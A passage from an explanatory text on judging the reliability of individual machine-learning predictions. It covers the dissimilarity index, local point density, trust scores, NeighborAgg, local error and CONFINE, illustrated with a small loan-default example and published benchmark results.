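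The number of neighbours was more informative than the boundary. Errors fell sharply as this number rose, although some compounds with very few neighbours had almost no error. *A new high-accuracy QSAR model based on ultra-curated data* (2026) still derives its reference value from average neighbour distances and the gap between $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. It also checks whether every small fragment of a new molecule occurs somewhere in the training set, which is a kind of range check for molecular structure. *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability* (Aniceto, Freitas and colleagues, 2016) went beyond coverage by shrinking the threshold of each compound that models predicted poorly.

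### The dissimilarity index and the area of applicability

Environmental maps raise the same problem on a larger scale. Ecologists train a model on data from sampled places, with features such as temperature and rainfall, and then use it to predict a value for every cell of a map. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) reports that one global map of soil worms shows predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although there were no samples from either region.

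Meyer and Pebesma measure how unfamiliar each cell is with a dissimilarity index. To calculate it:

1. Scale every feature by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of units.
2. Multiply each scaled feature by its importance in the model. One measure of importance is how much the model's squared error grows when the values of that feature are shuffled.
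3. Find the distance $d_k$ from the new case $k$ to the nearest training case.
4. Divide by $\bar d$, the average distance between all pairs of training cases:

$$\mathrm{DI}_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar d} .$$

An index of 0 means the new case is identical to a training case in every feature that matters to the model. An index above 1 means the new case is further from its nearest training case than two training cases typically are from each other.

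Meyer and Pebesma set a limit on the index using cross-validation, a common way to estimate a model's error. Developers divide the training cases into groups called folds, hold out each fold in turn, and test the model on it after training on the others. The resulting error describes predictions for cases as unfamiliar as the held-out ones. So Meyer and Pebesma also calculate the index for every training case, using the distance to the nearest training case in a different fold. They discard outliers, using the same cut-off as Sahigara and colleagues, and take the largest remaining value as the limit. Cases up to this limit form the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

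Nine loans are few enough to calculate the index by hand. One unit already counts the same on both features, so we can skip the first two steps. The average distance between two loans is 4.5, which gives an index of 0.16 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.31 for C. If each loan is its own fold, eight loans have their nearest neighbour at distance 1, for an index of 0.22. The isolated loan at (9,1) has an index of 1.11, which counts as an outlier, so the limit is 0.22. A is inside the limit, B is exactly on it and counts as inside, and C is outside. The hull put B outside and C inside.

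Now suppose that the folds are the three groups: the four repaid loans, the four defaults close together, and the loan at (9,1). Each loan's nearest neighbour must then come from another group. Most of these distances are 5, and the limit rises to 1.11, so all three applicants fall inside the area of applicability. But the error that applies to them is now much higher, because a model trained without the four repaid loans is trained only on defaults and would get all four wrong.

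### Tests on simulated maps

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on simulated data so that they would know the true value in every cell. They calculated 81 artificial variables from real European climate data, drew random samples of 25, 50, 75 or 100 places, and repeated each combination three times, for 972 prediction tasks. They made the predictions with a random forest. The true error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it.

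In one task with 50 samples, the cross-validation error was 0.08 for a variable between 0 and 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. These are all root mean square errors, which give large errors extra weight. Across the map, the index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the true error, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the forest's trees, the usual measure of uncertainty for such models, followed quite a different pattern from the true error.

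The choice of folds also changed the mapped area of applicability. In a variant with 500 samples in 50 tight clusters, random folds gave a cross-validation error of 0.019 and a small area, inside which the true error was 0.022. Holding out whole clusters raised the cross-validation error to 0.036 and made the area considerably larger, with a true error of 0.046 inside it. The cross-validation error was therefore roughly right for both areas, and the choice between them depends on whether the user wants predictions close to the clusters or far from them.

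The exact limit is partly a convention. In the preprint, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used the 95th percentile of the training cases' index values because it gave the best match between the two errors in the same kind of simulation. This put the limit for the detailed example at 0.59, compared with 0.64 in the published version. Cases with values between 0.59 and 0.64 were therefore above the limit in the preprint but below it in the published version, although the data and the model had not changed.

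A yes or no is rarely enough for a single case, so Meyer and Pebesma also tried to convert the index into an expected error. They repeated cross-validation with ten different sets of folds, from very similar to very dissimilar, and fitted a curve of error against index. Inside the area of applicability, the expected errors explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true errors across the 972 tasks. The index is much better at showing where the tested accuracy no longer applies than at ranking the cases inside that area.

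Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions but not a guarantee of them. They also list several weaknesses, including that taking the logarithm of a feature can change the area a lot while leaving a random forest's predictions practically unchanged, and that the weighting has no formal statistical justification.

The weighting can also hide the same kind of gap as the explanation. The earlier linear model of default risk gave age a weight of zero, and an importance of zero removes age from the distance. The 85-year-old applicant therefore gets the same index as the 38-year-old, although no past borrower was over 70. Meyer and Pebesma mention that experts could set the weights instead, which would help if the experts suspected that age matters.

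### Counting similar cases: local point density

The dissimilarity index uses only the nearest training case, so it doesn't measure how many others are nearby, as applicant B illustrates. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) adds the local point density, which is the number of training cases whose distance from the new case is within the limit for the area of applicability. Distances are scaled and weighted as they are for the index. Cross-validation sets the limit, so there is no need to choose a radius separately. A case outside the area has a density of 0 by definition. With each loan as its own fold, A has a density of 4, B of 1 and C of 0. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a free software package with one function that calculates the index, the density and the area together.

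Schumacher and colleagues compared the density with the index by simulating one variable across Europe and sampling it in two ways: at 100 random places, and at ten clusters of ten places, each within 100 km of a central point. They trained a random forest on each sample and predicted the variable in all 82,405 cells of the map. The area of applicability covered 90.1% of the map for the random design and 96.1% for the clustered one.

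In the random design, the cross-validation error (0.05) was close to the true error inside the area (0.044), while the true error across the whole map was 0.10. But the error varied a great deal inside the area. It was higher than the cross-validation error where few training cases were similar, and much lower where many were.

They then tested which of the two measures better predicts this variation. They sorted the training cases by density, calculated the cross-validation error in a window that slid along five cases at a time, and fitted a curve that could only fall as density rose. They did the same for the index, with a curve that could only rise. Then they compared each curve with the true error of the map cells in the same windows. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in true error that the curve explains.

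| Sampling design | $R^2$, dissimilarity index | $R^2$, local point density |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Clustered | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The density predicted error better than the index in both designs. Its advantage was larger in the clustered design, which matters more because real data are usually clustered. The density was often low where the index-based curve was badly wrong, so the count of nearby points added information that the distance to the nearest point lacked. In some parts of the clustered map, however, the density-based curve greatly overestimated the error.

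These figures describe the average error of many cells with similar densities, and only inside the area of applicability, so they do not mean that density explains 70% of the error of a single prediction. Individual errors vary much more, as the 21% in Meyer and Pebesma's calculation suggests. The figures also come from only two samples of the same simulated variable, with no repetitions to show how much the results depend on chance.

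Schumacher and colleagues' map of the number of plant species across South America, based on 703 sampled places, shows what the count can add. In the western Amazon, the index was low, which suggested good coverage, but the density was low too. A few samples came from environments similar enough to make the index small, but the predictions had very little other data to support them. Since nobody knows the true number of species in every cell, the map cannot show whether the predictions there were worse.

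### Noise, thresholds and missing features

In the simulations, the outcome followed almost exactly from the climate data, so most errors came from gaps in coverage. Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker link between training-data density and error where outcomes are noisy. Their species model explained only about half of the variation in the number of species, and much of its error was presumably unrelated to coverage. A high density therefore does not guarantee an accurate prediction, because the noise in the outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty) remains.

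One similar training case can be enough for a good prediction if there is little noise and the outcome changes slowly in that region. B's single neighbour defaulted, and if everyone with a debt near 9 defaults, the prediction for B is good. Schumacher and colleagues therefore treat density as an indication of how *likely* a good prediction is.

The count also depends on every choice made in setting the limit. If developers use random folds on clustered data, the limit becomes very small, and large parts of the map get a density of 0. Schumacher and colleagues recommend folds that imitate the real task, so that held-out cases are about as far from the training cases as the new cases will be, but they did not test other ways to set the limit. Because the density is an absolute count, a value of 18 means something different in a sample of 100 than in a sample of 100,000.

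Missing features are the hardest problem, because no measure of distance can include what nobody recorded. Suppose having a steady job strongly affects whether a borrower repays, but the lender never asked about employment. A new applicant without a job may have fifty close neighbours with similar debts and late payments, nearly all of them employed. Every measure described here would rate this applicant as well covered.

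## Do the nearest training cases agree with the prediction?

The three past loans nearest to applicant C all ended in default, yet the model predicts that C will repay. Measures of coverage cannot detect this conflict because they use only the features of past cases, not their outcomes.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed the trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* to measure how well the nearest training cases agree with a prediction. It is the distance from the new case to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. A score of 3 means that the nearest other class is three times as far away as the predicted class. A score below 1 means that another class is closer, so a classifier that always chose the nearest class would have made a different prediction. Calculating the score requires labelled past cases and the model's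 prediction, but no access to the model's inner workings.

### How to calculate the trust score

A single odd record close to the new case could change the ratio completely. The method therefore first reduces each class to its dense part, using two settings, a number of neighbours $k$ and a fraction $\alpha$ of cases to remove:

1. Separate the training cases by class.
2. For each case, find the radius of the smallest circle around it that contains $k$ cases of its own class, counting the case itself. A large radius means that the case is isolated.
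3. In each class, find the smallest limit that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the radii exceed, and remove the cases above it. The remaining cases are the dense part of the class, $\hat H$.
4. Measure the distance $d$ from the new case $x$ to the nearest remaining case of each class.
5. Divide the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class:

$$\xi = \frac{d(x, \hat H_{\text{other}})}{d(x, \hat H_{\text{predicted}})} .$$

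With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, each loan's radius is the distance to the nearest other loan with the same outcome. This is 1 for eight of the nine loans and 5 for the isolated default at (9,1). A fifth of the five defaults is one loan, so (9,1) is removed. A fifth of the four repaid loans is less than one loan, so all four stay.

| Applicant | Prediction | Distance to repaid loans | Distance to defaults | Trust score |
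|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repay | 0.71 | 4.95 | 7.0 |
| B | default | 8.06 | 4.47 | 1.8 |
| C | repay | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

The score gives a reason to trust the prediction for A and to doubt the one for C. Because there are only two classes, reversing a prediction inverts the ratio. If the cut-off were 5 instead of 7, the model would predict that C will default, and C's score would be 2.0.

Filtering has a large effect on B's score. With the loan at (9,1) included, B would score 8.1, more than A, because of one past borrower. Removing that loan makes the score more cautious but also discards the only past loan that resembles B. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for a free software version, describes an alternative that measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest case of each class instead of the nearest. With $k = 2$ and no loans removed, B again scores 1.8.

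The documentation also warns that the method may be unsuitable when features have very different scales. Multiplying all the late-payment values by ten would lower B's score from 1.8 to 0.6, although nothing about the borrowers would have changed.

The score requires classes, so it cannot assess a model that predicts a number. RETRO-VIZ is a counterpart for such models.

### A good ratio far from all the data

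B is closer to the defaulters than to the borrowers who repaid, but it is far from both. The nearest default still in the data is 4.5 units away, which is about the average distance between two past loans. B's score of 1.8 still looks acceptable, and a lender who sent every prediction with a score below 1 to a loan officer would not send this one.

The ratio cannot show this, because it stays the same when all distances grow by the same factor. An applicant 0.5 units from the defaulters and 0.9 from the others would also have a ratio of 1.8.

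Very high scores are more informative. Let $d$ be the distance from the new case to the nearest case of the predicted class, and $g$ the distance from that case to the nearest other class. A detour through that case cannot be shorter than the direct route to the other class, so

$$\xi \le \frac{d+g}{d} = 1 + \frac{g}{d} .$$

For B, $g$ is 5 and the score could not have been above 2.1. For an applicant with a debt of 90 and 20 late payments, far beyond any past loan, the score is 1.05. A score of 7 therefore means that the new case must be close to its class *compared with the gap between the classes*. If that gap is very wide, the case can still be far from every training case.

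A trust score near 1 means either that the new case lies between two classes or that it is so far from both that the difference in distance hardly matters. The score therefore needs a measure of coverage beside it, such as the number of past loans within 1.5 units, which is four for A and one for B.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues prove that a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. The Bayes-optimal classifier always predicts the most probable class for the given features. No classifier using the same features can be right more often, but even this one makes mistakes where outcomes are noisy. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the theorem is therefore about detecting unreasonable predictions, not wrong ones.

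The main assumptions are:

- The training cases are independent draws from one population, and every class occurs in it.
- Most cases of a class lie on a smooth surface, which may have far fewer dimensions than there are features. The share of stray cases is smaller than the fraction the filter removes.
- The density of cases changes smoothly but noticeably at the edge of each dense part, and no dense part is extremely thin anywhere.
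- Wherever a case is clearly closer to the dense part of one class than to that of another, the first class is the more probable one. "Clearly" means that the smaller distance divided by the larger is below $1-\gamma$, for some margin $\gamma$.

With unlimited data, a score below $1-\gamma$ implies disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, and a score above $1/(1-\gamma)$ implies agreement. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, these limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem doesn't cover scores between them. With limited data, the uncovered range is wider.

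The theorem's conclusion follows largely from the assumption about distances, which already makes distance a guide to the more probable class. The rest of the proof shows that a finite sample locates the dense parts accurately enough. This is a strong result, because the error shrinks at a rate that depends on the dimension of the surface and not on the number of features. But the assumption has to hold for every possible case, including those far from all the data. If it holds around B, a score of 1.8 is good evidence that "default" is the reasonable prediction. The lender cannot check whether it does, because there are hardly any past loans around B. Also, nobody knows $\gamma$ for a real data set, so a user cannot work out from the theorem which score is high enough.

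Filtering can also hide noise in the outcomes. Suppose a lender's records include 1,000 borrowers who defaulted, 950 in one tight group and 50 scattered among 150 borrowers who repaid. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the filter removes those 50. A new applicant who resembles the 150 then gets a high score for "repay", although a quarter of the similar past borrowers defaulted.

### Large gains on small tables, little on images

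Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small benchmark data sets, each with a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. They ranked the test cases by trust score and checked how often the classifier was right among the cases above each percentile. They then reversed the ranking and checked how often it was wrong. For comparison, they did the same with the classifier's confidence and with the ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest class. This ratio shows how clearly the neighbours favour one class, but not whether that class is the predicted one.

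The trust score did better than both across the data sets and classifiers, averaged over repeated random splits of the data. The comparison left out calibrated confidence, on the fair grounds that calibration usually changes the confidence values but not their order. However, it favoured the trust score in one respect, because $\alpha$ was chosen by cross-validation to give the best detection of errors, while the confidence score had no setting to tune.

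The trust score's advantage over the network's confidence shrank as the network improved. When the same network was trained for longer and longer on a data set of handwritten digits, the trust score still performed better, but by less each time. This is likely because a well-trained network has already learned most of what the neighbours could add.

For larger image sets, Jiang and colleagues skipped the filtering to save time. They measured distances between the networks' internal representations of the images instead of between pixels. The networks correctly classified 99.1% of handwritten digits (MNIST), 95.5% of house numbers (SVHN) and 93.6% of photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). On these three sets, the trust score found errors no better than confidence did, or only slightly better. They call the outcome on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, "essentially a negative result" and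 show it only in the appendix. High accuracy can't explain that outcome, because the network was right only 70.5% of the time.

### The reviewers' objections

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and some objections in its published reviews still apply. One reviewer thought the paper misused the word "trust", because trust is a person's attitude and the score takes no account of the user. The score has no fixed range, so a user who sees "1.8" cannot tell whether that is good. Converting scores to percentiles helps only a little, because a score in the 90th percentile does not mean a 90% chance of being right. The same reviewer noted that the percentiles in the experiments seemed to come from the test set. In practice a new case arrives alone, so its percentile has to be calculated from earlier cases.

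This reviewer also asked how well the nearest-neighbour classifier behind the score performs on its own. Another pointed out that when there are only two classes, a wrong "repay" can only be a "default", so if more than half of the lowest-scoring predictions are wrong, reversing them makes the model more accurate. A trust score that works very well on a two-class problem may therefore be a sign that the lender should use a better model.

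The second reviewer found the experiments persuasive but could not follow all the proofs. The third thought the analysis was correct and praised the method's simplicity. After reading the reply to the reviews, the first reviewer still advised against the name. I think the most important objection is practical, because a threshold on the trust score can't guide a decision until someone has measured its error rate.

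### NeighborAgg: learning how much the neighbours count

The trust score uses a fixed formula and ignores the classifier's confidence. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, replaced the formula with a small neural network, NeighborAgg, that learns from data how to combine the neighbours with the classifier's output:

1. For each class, find the $K$ training cases of that class nearest to the new case.
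2. Convert each distance $d$ into a similarity $e^{-d}$, which is 1 for an identical case and close to 0 for a distant one. List all the similarities as $h$.
3. Take the classifier's probabilities for the classes, $p$.
4. Calculate a new set of class probabilities,

$$t = \text{softmax}\big(W^{T}\sigma([W_h h,\; W_p p])\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $W$, $W_h$ and $W_p$ are tables of weights.

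5. The reliability score is the entry of $t$ for the class that the original classifier predicted.

The network learns its weights from validation cases with known outcomes, which the original classifier did not train on. This does not change the original classifier.

With $K = 2$, B's similarities are 0.37 and 0.01 for the two nearest defaults and practically zero for the repaid loans. For A, they are 0.49 and 0.49 for the repaid loans and at most 0.01 for the defaults. The similarities therefore show that B has one close neighbour and A has several, which the ratio does not. But for a case far from everything, all the similarities are nearly zero, and the score depends only on the classifier's own probabilities. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's probabilities can approach 1 far from the data, so NeighborAgg needs a coverage check too.

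Xiong and colleagues compared it with other scores on three tabular datasets: letters of the alphabet (20,000 cases, 26 classes), satellite measurements (6,435 cases, six classes) and credit-card customers who did or did not default (30,000 cases). The numbers below are AUROC values averaged over five runs. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50.

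| Data and classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 85.3 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| Letters, random forest | 93.9 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
| Letters, neural network | 90.7 | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| Satellite, logistic regression | 88.1 | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| Satellite, random forest | 90.3 | 88.5 | 91.2 |
| Satellite, neural network | 84.4 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| Credit cards, logistic regression | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
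| Credit cards, random forest | 68.9 | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| Credit cards, neural network | 69.0 | 60.2 | 69.7 |

NeighborAgg beat the other two methods in every row. The trust score beat plain confidence in only three of the nine rows, a much weaker result than in the original paper. The trust score did worst on the credit card data, which is the most like the loan example. Similar customers in that data probably often had different outcomes, which limits any method based on neighbours. Xiong and colleagues also measured distances on the original features, so differences in scale may have contributed.

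The largest gain, on letters with logistic regression, raises the first reviewer's question again. Logistic regression is a simple model for telling 26 letters apart, and NeighborAgg is in effect a second classifier, trained to predict the true class. When NeighborAgg detects nearly all of the logistic regression model's errors, its own predictions may be better to use.

On images, NeighborAgg scored 96.4 on MNIST, 91.5 on pictures of clothing and 87.5 on CIFAR-10. The trust score got 96.4, 91.3 and 87.0, and confidence got 90.5, 91.3 and 83.7. In tests on seven tables, the full method also did better than versions that used only the neighbours or only the classifier's output. The learned weights may explain why. On the satellite data, classes that gave little weight to the neighbours mostly gave a lot to the classifier's probability, with a correlation of −0.90. The neighbour search is fast,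 taking about as long on an ordinary processor for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as classifying them did.

All of these scores are only reliable if the recorded outcomes are right, so Xiong and colleagues also used NeighborAgg to look for wrong labels. They applied it to 1.3 million Quora questions that people had marked as sincere or insincere, and judged the 100 lowest-scoring "insincere" questions to be all mislabelled. Most plainly are, such as "How do I reset a LinkedIn password?", but the "insincere" label seems right for "What is a stock market and how do I club seals effectively?"

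### Later comparisons

The trust score has done less well in independent tests than in its inventors' own. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine ways of scoring predictions, including the trust score, on six sets of medical images. None consistently beat the largest softmax probability. The trust score did well on four of the sets but clearly worse than the softmax probability on the other two, images of kidney cells and chest X-rays. In plots of the networks' internal representations, the classes overlapped more in these two sets than in the other four. If images of different classes lie close together, the distances to the classes are similar, so their ratio carries little information.

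Other benchmarks show similar results for error detection in general. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that a simple softmax score was the best method overall in a large study of image classifiers. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports that no method from the literature beat the softmax probability across a realistic range of causes of failure, though averaging several randomly altered runs of the network did improve it. A review of earlier work in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that scores based on internal representations are meant more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than ordinary errors.

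Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested whether a distance adds anything to confidence by training a network on CIFAR-10 and measuring how far each image was from the average of its predicted class. This distance had an AUROC of 82.2%, against 92.3% for the softmax probability. Combining the probability with a measure of how widely the probabilities were spread gave 92.4%, but adding the distance lowered this to 88.1%. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold and a guaranteed error rate below 5%, a rule based on the spread alone could accept 84.8% of the test images, while the combined rule that included the distance could accept only 80.6%.

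This is weaker evidence against the trust score than it seems. Gogulapati points out that the distance is not the trust score. It lacks the comparison with the nearest other class, which the ratio is built on. The experiment also used only one data set and one training run. But it casts some doubt on the CIFAR-10 result of Xiong and colleagues. Confidence alone reached 92.3% in Gogulapati's network but only 83.7% in theirs, so the trust score may have done better there partly because the confidence baseline was weak. This comparison is rough because the networks differ.

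Researchers still use the trust score in other methods. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) deals with classifiers that output a set of possible classes, chosen to contain the right one at a promised rate. The sets meet that rate on average but can fall short of it for some kinds of case. The ideal correction would depend on where the classifier ranks the true class. That rank is unknown for a new case, so the method uses the trust score instead.

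*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for software that analyses tissue samples, treats trust scores as a supplement to explanations. It recommends setting a separate threshold for each hospital site or scanner, because changing the scanner can alter the distances, and checking the scores against known errors and disagreements between pathologists. It also recommends examining low-scoring predictions together with maps of the image regions that influenced them. However, it warns that a prediction based on an artefact, such as a flaw in the slide, can get a high score. Examining only low-scoring predictions would miss these cases.

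## How large were the model's errors on similar cases?

The trust score compares a prediction with the outcomes of nearby training cases, but it ignores what the model predicted for those cases. Local error uses those predictions. It is the model's average error on the training or validation cases nearest to the new case, and it turns the local fit principle into a number:

1. Among the cases with known outcomes, find the $k$ nearest to the new case $x$. Call this set $N_k(x)$.
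2. For each of them, take the difference between the recorded outcome $y_i$ and the model's prediction $\hat y_i$.
3. Average the sizes of these differences:

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} |y_i - \hat y_i| .$$

4. Use $e(x)$ as the expected size of the error on the new case.

For a classifier, the local error is the share of the neighbours that it got wrong.

The last step assumes that the model does about as well on the new case as on its neighbours, which is plausible only if there are enough neighbours and they are close. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of the cases in a region, a sample of ten neighbours will include no mistakes about 35% of the time. A larger $k$ gives a steadier average but includes cases less like the new one. Every new case has $k$ nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so local error needs to be reported with a measure of how many cases are close,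 such as the local point density.

In the loan example, the rule classifies all nine past loans correctly, so the local error is zero for A, B and C. The rule correctly predicted default for C's three nearest neighbours, but its cut-off runs between them and C, which the local error does not show. Classifying nine loans correctly is also weak evidence when the same loans were used to choose the rule.

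### Training errors and held-out errors

A lender's model predicts how many days late a borrower's next payment will be. It has memorised its training data, so it returns the recorded outcome for any borrower in that data. For anyone else, it averages the outcomes of similar borrowers in the data. Three past borrowers resemble a new applicant.

| Borrower | Days late | Prediction with the borrower in the training data | Prediction with the borrower held out |
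|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Third | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Average error | | 0 | 16 |

The new applicant is not in the records, so the relevant local error is 16 days, not zero. Cross-validation gives a held-out error like this for every training case.

Few models memorise their data this completely, but training errors can still mislead. Aniceto and colleagues plotted accuracy against the disagreement within a set of models, for the training compounds and for each of two held-out sets. The plot for the training compounds was much too optimistic, and they call the common practice of defining an applicability domain from training data misleading.

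Han and colleagues used training errors to check their temperature and humidity forecasts. They flagged a forecast if the average error on its three nearest training points was more than twice the 90th percentile of all training errors. Depending on the site, the typical error of the flagged forecasts was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the average for all forecasts, so at some sites the flagged forecasts were more accurate than the rest.

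They had more success with larger groups. They fitted a single decision tree to the training errors to divide the data into groups with high and low error, then flagged forecasts in groups whose typical error was at least twice the overall one. In one model, a certain combination of wind and time of day had an average error of 0.90, compared with 0.67 overall. This method flagged 7.3% of forecasts, with typical errors 1.1 to 1.7 times the average. It also used training errors, but each group had to contain at least 1% of the data, which makes its average much steadier than an average over three points. The two methods also had different thresholds, so group size may not explain all of the difference in their results.

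### The spread of outcomes is not the size of the errors

"Local variance" can refer to two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the spread of the true outcomes among the neighbours, which doesn't depend on the model. The other is the size of the model's errors on them. (A third use of the term, for how much predictions vary when developers retrain the model, belongs to a different family of signals.)

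The first two can point in opposite directions, as with these two groups of three neighbours:

| | Days late | Held-out predictions | Standard deviation of outcomes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 11, 19, 31 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 20, 20, 20 | 35, 35, 35 | 0 | 15 |

The outcomes in group 1 vary widely, but the features explain nearly all of the variation and the model has learned the relationship, so its errors are small. The outcomes in group 2 are identical, yet the model has the same error on every case. A user who saw only the spread of outcomes would therefore trust the less accurate predictions in group 2.

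If the neighbours are so alike that the model gives them all the same prediction $\hat y$, there is an exact relation between the two quantities:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (y_i - \hat y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2 + (\bar y - \hat y)^2 .$$

Here $\bar y$ is the neighbours' average outcome. The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the variance of the outcomes, and the second is the model's systematic mistake. For group 2, the equation is 225 = 0 + 225. Comparing the squared error with the variance therefore helps separate noisy outcomes from poor fit. If the squared error is far larger, a better model would help. If the two are about equal, the remaining error comes from noise or unrecorded features.

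### CONFINE and CONFIVE

Briesemeister, Rahnenführer and Kohlbacher (2012), in *No Longer Confidential*, built and compared two measures of how reliable a prediction is. CONFINE uses the model's average squared error on the nearest training cases, while CONFIVE uses the variance of those cases' outcomes. Both work with any model that predicts a number, and cross-validation sets the number of neighbours.

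They convert the scores into intervals to make them easier to read. They rank the training cases by score, collect the model's errors on cases with scores similar to the new case's, and take the range that contains, say, 80% of those errors. Using only the neighbours' errors gave worse intervals, possibly because there were too few errors to work with.

In their main test, Briesemeister and colleagues compared the width of the intervals with the size of the actual errors. They divided the correlation between the two by the highest correlation possible, which would occur if the widest intervals had gone to the largest errors. The resulting score is 1 for a perfect signal and about 0 for a useless one. They used 12 sets of peptides (short protein fragments), with data on how strongly each peptide binds to an immune-system molecule, and eight much smaller sets of chemicals. They tested two types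 of model, linear regression and support vector regression, which can fit curves.

| Signal | Peptides, linear | Chemicals, linear | Peptides, curved | Chemicals, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFINE (neighbours' errors) | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| CONFIVE (spread of outcomes) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Difference between prediction and neighbours' average outcome | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
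| Average distance to training cases | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Number of neighbours | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Disagreement among retrained models | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

CONFINE beat both measures of coverage (distance and number of neighbours) in all four columns. Another signal clearly beat it only once, when disagreement among retrained models scored 0.20 on the chemicals with linear regression.

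All the scores are low, however. A score of 0.27 means that interval width is a weak guide to the error of any one prediction. Width is more useful for choosing among many predictions. On the peptides with linear regression, the predictions with the narrowest CONFINE intervals had a 39% lower average squared error than all predictions together. On the chemicals with linear regression, the reduction was only 9%, and choosing by distance instead raised the error by 10%.

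Sample size mattered most. On artificial data, CONFINE scored 0.05 with at most 100 cases and 0.22 with more than 100. CONFIVE scored only 0.05 even on the larger sets. A likely reason is that the noise was equally strong throughout each data set, so errors differed between regions mainly because the model fitted some of them badly, and CONFIVE uses the spread of outcomes, which does not measure fit.

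### Neighbours from a random forest

CONFINE measures distance on the features the model uses but gives each of them the same weight, so a feature that hardly affects the prediction can determine which cases count as neighbours. A random forest provides its own measure of similarity, which MAPLE also uses. Two cases are similar if many trees put them in the same small group, called a leaf.

Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, use a version of this similarity that reproduces the forest's prediction exactly as a weighted average of training outcomes:

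$$\hat y(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i .$$

As in MAPLE, the training cases in the new case's leaf share a total weight of 1 in each tree, and $w_i$ is case $i$'s average weight over the trees. Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases, and a case drawn twice counts twice. For example, if the new case shares its leaf with P and Q in the first of two trees and only with Q in the second, P has a weight of 1/4 and Q has a weight of 3/4. If the model's error was 10 on P and 2 on Q, the weighted local error is 10 × 1/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 4.

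Rosaler and colleagues at the investment firm BlackRock applied this to trades in American corporate bonds. Many bonds trade less than once a day, so a fair price is hard to know. Their forest predicted how far the next trade's price would be from the previous day's close. On average, about 500 of the 7,500 training trades were enough to closely approximate the forest's prediction.

For one trade that the forest predicted badly, the weighted error on similar training trades was 36.67, about twice the average of 18.27 for the whole training set. The similar trades also had widely spread outcomes and lay at the edge of the data, where there were few others. For a trade that the forest predicted well, the weighted error was 7.23. The paper gives no unit for these figures.

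The average error on new trades also rose steadily with the weighted error of their neighbours, which is stronger evidence than two chosen examples. Rosaler and colleagues do not compare this signal with any other, so we cannot tell from the trades whether it works better than a simple distance. They also use training errors, which are probably too low. With a random forest, it is easy to get held-out errors instead, without any retraining. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases, so the held-out error for a case can be calculated by averaging the predictions of only the trees that were not trained on it.

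### The reliability-density neighbourhood

Local error and coverage can also form a single signal. The reliability-density neighbourhood of Aniceto and colleagues treats Sahigara and colleagues' distance thresholds as circles around the training compounds, and shrinks the circles around compounds that models predict poorly. It multiplies each radius by

$$W_i = (1 - \text{STD}_i) \times \text{agreement}_i .$$

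Both terms come from a set of models trained on different random samples of the data. $\text{STD}_i$ is the standard deviation of their predictions for compound $i$, and $\text{agreement}_i$ is the share of the models that predict its class correctly. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and an agreement of 0.9, a circle's radius shrinks to 81% of its original length.

Agreement is only one part of the formula because the models can all make the same mistake. For pemirolast, a drug in one of the test sets, the models' predictions had a standard deviation of only 0.03, among the lowest in the set. That suggested a very reliable prediction, but it was wrong. When Aniceto and colleagues enlarged the circles step by step, pemirolast was among the last 30% or so of compounds to fall inside one.

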